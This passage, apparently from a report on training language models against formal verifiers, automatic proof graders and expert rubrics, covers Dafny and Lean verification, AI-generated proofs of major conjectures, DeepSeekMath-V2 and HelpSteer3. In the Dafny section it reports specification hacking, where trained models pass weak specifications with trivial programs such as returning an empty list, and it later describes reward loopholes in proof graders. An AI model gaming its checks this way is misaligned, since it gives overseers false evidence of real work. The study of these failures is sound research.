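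Raters could still have had an indirect effect. The off-the-shelf models had been through general chatbot training, which may have taught them to prefer code that looks finished over code that is easy to prove correct. Researchers could test this, like the conjecture about rhyme, by giving the same Dafny tasks to an open model before and after its preference training. Neither study ran that comparison, so the evidence better supports scarce data and hard search as explanations.

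### Training against a verifier

Tan also used the Dafny verifier as a reward in RLVR. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with a formal specification for each. The training loop had four steps:

1. An open model receives a specification and writes several candidate solutions.
2. A program inserts each candidate into a complete Dafny file.
3. The compiler checks that the file is valid Dafny, and the verifier checks whether the code meets the specification. The outcomes determine the reward.
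4. A learning algorithm makes the better candidates more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), along with some variants. In its standard form, it compares each candidate with the others for the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of eight candidates passes and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing candidate's advantage is about 2.6 and each failing candidate's is about −0.4. Training then pushes the model strongly towards the passing candidate. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

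This makes a weak starting model hard to train. Tan's initial reward was 2.2%. If that were the chance of success on every attempt, a group of eight would contain at least one success only about 16% of the time. The model would learn nothing from the other 84% of groups, even though the verifier had judged every attempt correctly. Tan also trained models on selected Dafny examples and on attempts by stronger models, so that reinforcement learning would have more successes to learn from.

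In the initial experiments, the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then found that some of this increase came from specification hacking, in which a model satisfies a weak specification without solving the intended problem, for example by returning an empty list when the specification requires only that the output be sorted. The verifier correctly accepted these programs because they met their specifications.

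Tan responded by removing tasks whose specifications were incomplete or easy to exploit. The next version of the training also let the model read the verifier's feedback and revise its answer over several turns. On the cleaned tasks, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This final rate is better evidence of real ability than the earlier 58.1%, but the difference between them does not measure how much of the earlier success was fake, because the tasks and the number of attempts had both changed.

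A general rater may do better than a proof checker on this kind of failure. A rater who cannot read Dafny would still know that something was wrong if a sorting program returned an empty list. Replacing raters with a verifier avoids their errors about proofs but loses the common sense they apply to the output.

### Finding weak specifications

One safeguard is to run hidden unit tests, which compare a program's output on particular inputs with the expected answer. Some of the Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues collected come with such tests. The researchers hid them from the models, which can easily design programs that pass every test they have seen, and ran them only after the proof had passed. A single test with [3, 1, 2] as input and [1, 2, 3] as the expected output would expose the empty-list program. Tests cover only a few inputs, but people can write them without training in formal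 logic.

Bursuc and colleagues also checked the specifications, many of which they had used language models to translate from one formal language to another. A language model compared each translation with its source, and the researchers read a random sample by hand. They found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation, but in other cases the human authors had left out requirements that were in their own plain-language description.

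Clover, a method for checking generated Dafny programs, looks for such gaps by comparing a program's code, its formal specification and its docstring (a short description in ordinary language). It checks each pair for consistency. The Dafny verifier tests whether the code meets the specification. For the other comparisons, a language model rebuilds one of the three from another, and Clover tests whether the result is equivalent to the original. For example, the model might write a new specification from the docstring alone, and Clover would then check whether it means the same as the original specification. Clover accepts the program only if all the comparisons succeed.

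In the sorting example, the empty-list program would pass the Dafny verifier. But a model that read "return the numbers of the input in increasing order" should write a specification that includes the permutation condition. The new specification would not match the old one, so Clover would reject the program.

Clover doesn't need a rater for each program, but it needs a correct docstring. If the docstring omits a requirement, the code and the specification can omit it too, and all three will agree. A language model may also fill gaps in a specification without reporting them. If it is asked to write code for a method called "Sort" whose specification requires only that the output be in order, it will probably write a proper sorting program, because it was trained on thousands of them. If the original code also sorts properly, the two programs will match, and comparing them won't reveal the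 missing requirement.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

The most prominent recent example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that such a flow can break down, and the company released a written proof and a Lean formalisation. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the solution concerns the forced version of the problem and describes a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite.

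OpenAI says, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that its agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started work. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. A year earlier, off-the-shelf models had failed most of the Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark. Formalising a long proof differs from writing a verified program, and OpenAI used far more computing power than an ordinary benchmark run does. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a lack of competent raters prevents language models from writing Lean.

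The Lean check became a main reason for believing the result. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence, though few could follow the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper "is not written for humans". The mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he did not think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

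*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 6 October 2026) reports that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The paper explains that this can happen when an AI starts with a correct Lean translation of the theorem's statement, drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

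They demonstrated this with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

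In OpenAI's proof, they examined two mismatches closely. One concerns Lemma 8.6, which bounds the size of a function and its derivatives after an operation called N⁻¹, the reverse of taking a derivative in a fixed direction. For derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

Paper: size of N⁻¹F up to order m ≤ C × (size of F up to order m + 4)

Lean: size of N⁻¹F up to order m ≤ K × (size of F up to order m + 5)

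C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of F. This difference arises because the paper sums over the function's frequencies using terms that shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses terms that shrink like the inverse fourth power. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so the mismatch doesn't suggest that the paper's bound is false, but Lean has not checked that bound.

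The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions with the same starting conditions must be identical. Both versions bound a quantity that involves the difference in pressure between the two solutions. The paper's bound depends on the local size of the difference in velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare. The paper also relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, which the Lean proof avoids, so anyone checking whether the paper is right would still have to check that the theorem applies.

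Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper's lemmas and reasoning need the same peer review as any other proof. Hansen similarly says in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution but that its contents differ from the paper's. The same article reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy and that the study is still a preprint.

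OpenAI has a partial defence. Its code repository describes the Lean files as formalisations of the "results presented in" the paper, and a result can have more than one proof. This defence works for the main theorem but less well for Lemma 8.6, because the lemma's bound is itself one of the paper's results and the closest Lean theorem proves something weaker.

As in the sorting example, the condition "Lean accepts a proof of the theorem" is clear but leaves out a requirement that many readers would have assumed, that the Lean proof follows the paper. Developers could partly fix this by stating every numbered lemma in Lean exactly as it appears in the paper and proving each one. Lean could check those proofs, but somebody who understands both fluid equations and Lean would still have to confirm that the statements match. The written reasoning between the lemmas could also contain errors that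 are not in the Lean version.

Another idea is to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematical language and publish that as the paper. Bastounis and colleagues object that readers would then need to know whether this translation was faithful, which is the same problem in reverse. They also argue that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a task that no program can always solve. This claim covers every possible text, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it does not prevent experts from checking a particular paper, as their own study shows.

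Language models can help with that checking. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. But their questions named the passages and said the researchers were concerned about them, so the answers do not show that the model would have found the problems without guidance. The researchers still had to compare the paper and the code by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking.

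At a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job. The amount of material to check is growing quickly. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, on the day the mismatch study appeared.

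## Research mathematics

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, which Lean cannot check. A developer who wants to train a model on such proofs needs another way to judge them. The easiest is to choose problems with known answers and reward the model when its final answer matches.

### Right answers and sound proofs

A short program can compare two answers, so this method needs no raters. But it ignores how the model reached its answer. Suppose that a problem asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x when x is positive. A model might try 1/2, 1 and 2, get 2.5, 2 and 2.5, and answer 2. That is correct, but three trials cannot rule out a smaller value somewhere else. A sound solution would point out that

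x + 1/x − 2 = (√x − 1/√x)²

and that a square is never negative. Both solutions earn the full reward.

More training on this problem would not favor sound solutions over bad arguments that reach the right answer. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training does not change the ratio of the probabilities of two solutions with the same reward. Suppose a model initially solves the problem soundly 20% of the time, reaches the right answer by a bad argument 30% of the time, and fails 50% of the time. Training can remove nearly all the failures, but 60% of the right answers will still rest on bad arguments. In practice a model trains on many problems at once, and sound reasoning earns more reward on those where guessing fails, so the share of right answers that rest on bad arguments may be lower.

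Many theorems have no numerical answer to check. If a problem asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the proof is the whole answer. *FrontierMath*, a set of expert-level problems, avoids this difficulty by asking only for short numeric or symbolic answers. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that this makes automatic grading practical but makes the task quite unlike writing a research proof. One false statement can invalidate a proof even if every later step follows correctly from it, and the proof may still look correct.

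In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave language models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs, and had experienced graders mark the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%, although similar models were already doing well in contests that ask only for a number. Some of the tested models put a box around a final answer even when the problem asked only for a proof, probably because they had been trained on final answers. The language models that the team tried as graders awarded far too many points.

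These scores soon went out of date. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also requires proofs.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a method for rewarding proofs. The team first collected about 17,500 contest problems that require proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details received 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw received 0.

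The team then trained a language model to grade proofs in the same way. They call it a verifier, although unlike Lean it can be wrong. It first lists the faults it finds in a proof and then gives a grade. Apart from a check on the format, its reward was

1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

This reward has a loophole. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because of a gap in the last step. A verifier that also gives 0, but objects to a valid first step, earns the full reward. Anyone who followed its criticism would repair the wrong part of the proof.

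Experts also rated the verifier's criticisms, and the team used those ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults exist and whether they justify the grade. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that the verifier no longer received a high reward for a correct grade with an invented fault. On proofs held back from training, the average score for criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those scores, so they are weak evidence that a mathematician would see the same improvement.

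The last model is the prover. It writes a proof and then assesses its own work, in the same format as the verifier. Its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

The self-assessment scores well if its grade matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts its criticisms. A prover that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect receives a reward of 0. If it instead correctly explains why the proof fails, it receives 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. Admitting mistakes therefore raises the prover's reward, and fixing them before it submits the proof raises it much more.

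As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Grading them all by hand would have taken too long, so the verifier read each new proof many times and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. A proof received the lowest grade if enough valid criticisms supported that grade, and 1 if no reading found a valid fault. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human grading.

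The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in which the best human score was 90. To get these results, it wrote many proofs, checked each one up to 64 times and revised the most promising. Repeated checks help with flaws that the verifier sometimes misses. If the verifier detects a flaw in only 5% of independent checks, 64 checks will catch it at least once about 96% of the time. If the verifier never detects the flaw, extra checks won't help. During training, a proof with such a flaw would enter the data with full marks, and the coverage gap would return even though no human rater had made a mistake.

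### Automatic graders and mathematicians

Newer graders agree closely with people on contest problems. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) tested one on 50 proofs against a panel of IMO medallists, who did not see its marks. Both marked out of 7 and counted 5 or more as a solution. They agreed on 48 proofs, accepting 36 and rejecting 12. The medallists accepted the other two, which the grader had given 0, and considered one of them perfect. The grader and the medallists gave the same mark to 30 proofs, and the grader gave a lower mark to the other 20.

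A strict grader is better for training than a lenient one, because rejecting a good proof loses only one example, while accepting a bad proof can teach the policy to write more like it. None of the 36 proofs the grader accepted in the test was wrong, but with so few acceptances the true error rate among them could still be as high as about 8%. A policy trained against the grader might also find weaknesses that these proofs didn't reveal. The grader also had a reference solution for every problem, which nobody can supply for an open problem.

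Developers can make a panel of graders stricter by changing how they combine the votes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models matched leading commercial models on pass-or-fail decisions at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring every vote to be a pass reduced false acceptances, while a majority vote rejected fewer good proofs. For example, suppose that a grader passes 90% of good proofs and 20% of bad ones, and that three votes are independent:

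| Rule | Good proofs accepted | Bad proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 90% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 1% |

Real graders do worse than this because their errors overlap, like those of the model judges that missed the same faults in Tang poetry.

Research problems are harder to grade. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), language models graded written proofs and supporting code for research-level problems in computational mathematics. A structured grading procedure cut false acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. Agreement with human graders on the code rose from 54.2% to only 63.3%.

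First Proof, a series of tests organised by mathematicians, relies on human graders for this reason. Contributors choose research problems they have solved but whose solutions they have not published. Scientific American reported that in the first round, in early 2026, experts were questioning some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers revealed the real ones. OpenAI, which attempted all ten problems, wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

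The second round tested four systems on ten new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that for seven of the ten, referees judged at least one submission to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions. That figure combines results from all four systems, so each system may have solved fewer than seven.

### Hundreds of results at once

By late 2026, language models were producing research results in mathematics. A disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture came in May. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results from August that solve or make substantial progress on long-standing problems. The Navier–Stokes result came in September. In October, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI announced a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to rotate an infinitely thin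 needle. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. These results make it implausible that a shortage of competent raters is keeping models from proving new theorems. The harder tasks now are checking the proofs, making them readable and deciding which ones matter.

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October raised all of these problems together. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says that an unreleased internal model produced the results and that an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton advised it on publishing them. The manuscripts form 372 families, which can each contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*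 reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, which cites OpenAI's repository. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, puts the number at 300 in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026). OpenAI warned that some unformalised results might contain errors.

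OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and, in one case, updating a citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

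Mathematicians disagreed about the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard University called it the start of "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious. He was most worried about the proofs without a Lean version. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell which kinds of problem it handles badly.

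Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and described the release of more than 700 files at once as a show of power.

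Some mathematicians also complained about readability. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. One of Lee's senior colleagues found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better than before.

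A reward for correctness alone would not train a model to write clearly. Lean does not assess style, and a grader like DeepSeek's checks mainly for errors and gaps. OpenAI has not published how it trained this model, so this may not be why its papers are hard to read. General raters would struggle to judge clarity, because they could not easily tell a badly written proof from a necessarily difficult one.

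Importance is even harder to reward. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him. One of those seven had a Lean proof. An earlier OpenAI result, about a group that lacks a certain property, stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge. Scientific American reports that after studying it as he would a human paper, he and his colleagues found it less novel than it first seemed, because the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Mathematicians routinely combine old ideas, but it took specialists who knew those papers to see how much of the result was new.

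### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI handled its next major result more cautiously, and mathematicians criticised it for that too. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for showing that the theory has a rigorous mathematical foundation and that it has a mass gap, meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part, existence. According to the announcement, quoted in Peter Woit's blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, OpenAI's models had produced a written proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October.

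The company did not publish the proof. It asked the Nobel laureate David Gross, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form a committee to examine it. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the other members as Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it, but OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians called for immediate release.

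On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the members had checked that the code corresponded to the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which they still withheld. By late November, after further criticism, they had released the proof too, along with related material on other theories.

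The remaining dispute is about how much the theorem achieves. Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, who helped write the official description of the prize problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but thinks the mass gap is still far off. Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result does not even solve the existence part. The official description excludes existence proofs based on compactness unless other methods establish the properties of the resulting theory. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit but may reveal little about that limit. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this kind.

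Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Witten, sat on the committee, so the committee did not lack expertise on this point. But confirming that a Lean theorem is a valid existence result does not settle whether it is the one the prize requires. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit also objects to OpenAI's description of another part of the work as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. A proof checker can't catch that kind of mistake, because it is in the description of the theorem.

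### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that machine-checked proofs could never earn the trust that mathematicians give to ordinary ones. They described a published proof as an argument addressed to other mathematicians rather than a complete logical derivation. Those mathematicians read it, explain it to colleagues, look for simpler versions and use the theorem in their own work, and each of these is another chance to notice an error. Theorems that survive this process become trusted, and most of the rest are forgotten.

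"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, argued against the formal verification of programs. It predicted that the proofs would be so long and tedious that nobody would read them for pleasure, discuss them or reuse their ideas. Without readers, it argued, there would be no social process and so no good reason to trust the proofs. The Yang–Mills code fits this description of an unread proof very well.

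The best reply to the 1979 argument is that people do not have to examine every formal proof separately. A proof checker such as Lean checks every proof with a small core program. Specialists can study that core, write independent versions of it and compare the results. If they trust the core, they can trust a million-line proof that no one has read, provided that people understand its definitions and final statement. Human readers are also less reliable than the 1979 argument suggests. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and no one found the flaw for eleven years.

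This reply is convincing about whether a theorem is true, but less so about the other things mathematicians get from a proof, such as the reason the theorem holds and methods that work elsewhere. People must also still decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means, which is what Woit and OpenAI disagree about. But a formal proof can also be a starting point for the social process. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into human-readable documents.

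### The supply of referees

Someone still has to read those documents, and few people can. The second round of First Proof produced 39 submissions, and at least two specialists reported on each, so a test of only ten problems took at least 78 reports.

At the same rate, the 58% or so of OpenAI's manuscripts without a Lean proof would need more than 800 reports. If each took a week, one person would need about 16 years to write them. Many would take longer. Lee notes that refereeing a long technical paper can take years. The work is also hard to share, because a number theorist may be no better able than a general rater to judge a paper on operator algebras, and some of the problems probably interest only a handful of people.

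Training would need far more labels than this. A modest run that generates eight proofs for each of 1,000 research problems produces 8,000 proofs to grade. No developer could get expert reports on all of them, even at high pay, because the same mathematicians also referee one another's papers. Expert labels for research proofs are therefore likely to remain scarce, and they will be more useful for training and testing automatic graders, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, than as direct rewards.

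Formalisation reduces the work of checking proofs but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, used Lean for a benchmark of 68 open problems because checking written proofs takes so much labour. Fifty of the problem statements already existed in Lean, and AI translated the other 18. The organisers are not Lean experts and warn that some of the translations may contain mistakes, but checking 18 short statements is still much quicker than refereeing 18 proofs.

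### AI checks of mathematical papers

Language models can also save referees time by looking for errors in human-written papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of algebra. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a proof he co-wrote in 2023. A former student had already found that error, but Castillo-Ramirez had not told the model about it.

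He argues that this is useful because a reported mistake is quick to check. If a model flags a lemma as false when n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. But he does not know how many mistakes the model missed in the other papers.

An experiment in economics suggests that models could miss many errors. Alexis Akira Toda, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that he had helped to identify or correct. None of the models found a true error without substantial guidance, although ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs. This is compatible with Castillo-Ramirez's result, which measured how often reported errors were real rather than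 how often models found the real errors. The models and fields also differed, and both samples were small.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gives figures for a much larger sample in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post work before peer review, and search for explicit counterexamples. After verification, each paper fell into one of four groups:

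| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Clear intention, but a gap in the literal statement | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Major errors fell sharply, to 1.46%, but that is only two of 137 papers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The rise in papers without a counterexample is much too large to be due to chance.

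Both columns probably understate the number of flawed papers. The search covered only main theorems and looked for counterexamples, which cannot reveal a wrong proof of a true theorem.

Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason for the change is that some authors now check their papers with AI before posting and fix the errors it finds. In more than a quarter of arXiv papers from the later period, authors acknowledged using AI, though not necessarily for checking. He also suggests that models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped write. The mix of subjects may also have changed between the two periods.

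Even if Gehrunger is right about authors, the real improvement may be smaller than the drop in reported errors. If authors correct everything that one model can find, their papers will look clean to a similar model, even if they still contain errors that both models miss. Scoring a policy with the reward model that trained it has the same problem. To measure the real improvement, specialists would have to referee a random sample of papers from each period without knowing the dates or the model's findings.

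## Feedback from experts and rubrics written by them

Physicians, senior programmers and professional writers are in short supply, as mathematicians are, so a developer who can pay for some of their time has to decide how to use it. The experts can compare pairs of answers, as general raters do, or write criteria for other people or models to apply. They can also review a small sample of answers, and the developer can use their reviews to correct a cheaper judge.

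### Expert comparisons

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how Nvidia collected 40,476 comparisons for a public dataset. More than half came from raters who had to meet an extra requirement:

| Subset | Comparisons | Extra requirement for raters | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
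| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

Scale AI recruited the raters for the first three subsets, and a second vendor, Translated, recruited those for the last. More than 6,400 people took part. For each pair of answers, at least three raters marked which was better and by how much on a six-step scale, and gave a short reason. They could search the web but not use language models. Raters without a programming background skipped tasks that required real code. Everyone skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset has few prompts in some of the fields where expert judgement matters most.

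The weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, and values near 0.9 would normally mean raters almost always agreed. But Nvidia calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. It kept the three closest judgements out of the three to five for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. General raters reached the same kappa as the scientists and programmers, so these figures don't show that specialists are more reliable.

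Another filter removed every pair that any rater had marked as having no valid answer. This should help with cases like the number theory question, where both answers were wrong, if at least one rater notices.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of the data and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench checks whether a reward model scores a correct answer above one with an error, which may be as small as a single word. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer has an advantage in length or formatting. JudgeBench tests the same kind of comparison on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code questions.

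| Training labels | RM-Bench, all pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| STEM only | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code only | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| General, STEM and code | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Other languages only | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (older) | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |

The best scores in the table are about ten points above the best reward-model scores previously reported on the two benchmarks. Some of that gain comes from the newer starting model. When Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on the older Nvidia dataset, the gap shrank to about five points.

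None of these comparisons isolates the effect of expertise. The STEM and general subsets differed in their questions as well as their raters, and the general subset was nearly four times as large. A proper test would have general raters and scientists judge the same STEM pairs, then train one reward model on each set of labels.

The results give no clear sign that expertise helped. Reward models trained on science graduates' labels did slightly better than those trained on general labels on RM-Bench and slightly worse on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the reward model trained only on programmers' labels scored 54.8%, and the one trained only on general labels scored 59.5%, although the general raters had judged no code. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because Nvidia had told the programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark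 tests only whether the code works. The instructions experts receive may therefore matter as much as their qualifications.

The reward model trained on labels from English-language tasks also learned to prefer longer answers. It chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the reward model trained on other languages, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two groups of raters worked for different vendors and saw different prompts, so it is hard to say why one group cared less about length.

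Yet the reward model that was less influenced by length was also less useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama policy against each of the two and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from real users. The policy's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, but only to 69.8 with the other. Some of this difference may come from Arena Hard's judge, a language model that may itself favour longer answers. The result still suggests that a reward model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well a policy trained with it will perform.

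### From criteria to a score

A rubric uses expert knowledge differently. Suppose that a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C. A physician might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help straight away | +10 |
| Explains that a fever can be serious at this age | +4 |
| Uses words that a worried parent can follow | +2 |
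| Suggests waiting a day or two to see whether the fever passes | −8 |

A common way to calculate the score is to add up the points and divide by the highest possible total, here 16. An answer that tells the parent in simple words to get help but gives no reason earns 12 points and scores 0.75. A warm, well-written answer that explains the risk but suggests waiting until tomorrow earns 4 + 2 − 8 = −2 points, which counts as zero.

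A general rater might prefer the second answer. But almost anyone, including a language model, can tell whether an answer advises the parent to get help. The physician contributes the knowledge that this criterion belongs in the rubric and deserves the most points. Once the physician has written the rubric, a model can use it to grade thousands of answers to the same question.

The weakness is that the score doesn't reflect anything the physician left out of this rubric. An answer that met all the positive criteria but also recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine would still get full marks.

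The best-known expert-written rubrics are in HealthBench, a 2025 test of health advice. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 decides which criteria each answer meets. *ClinConsensus* is a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case. It gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them, so a model can't get a respectable score from many answers that each meet only a few.

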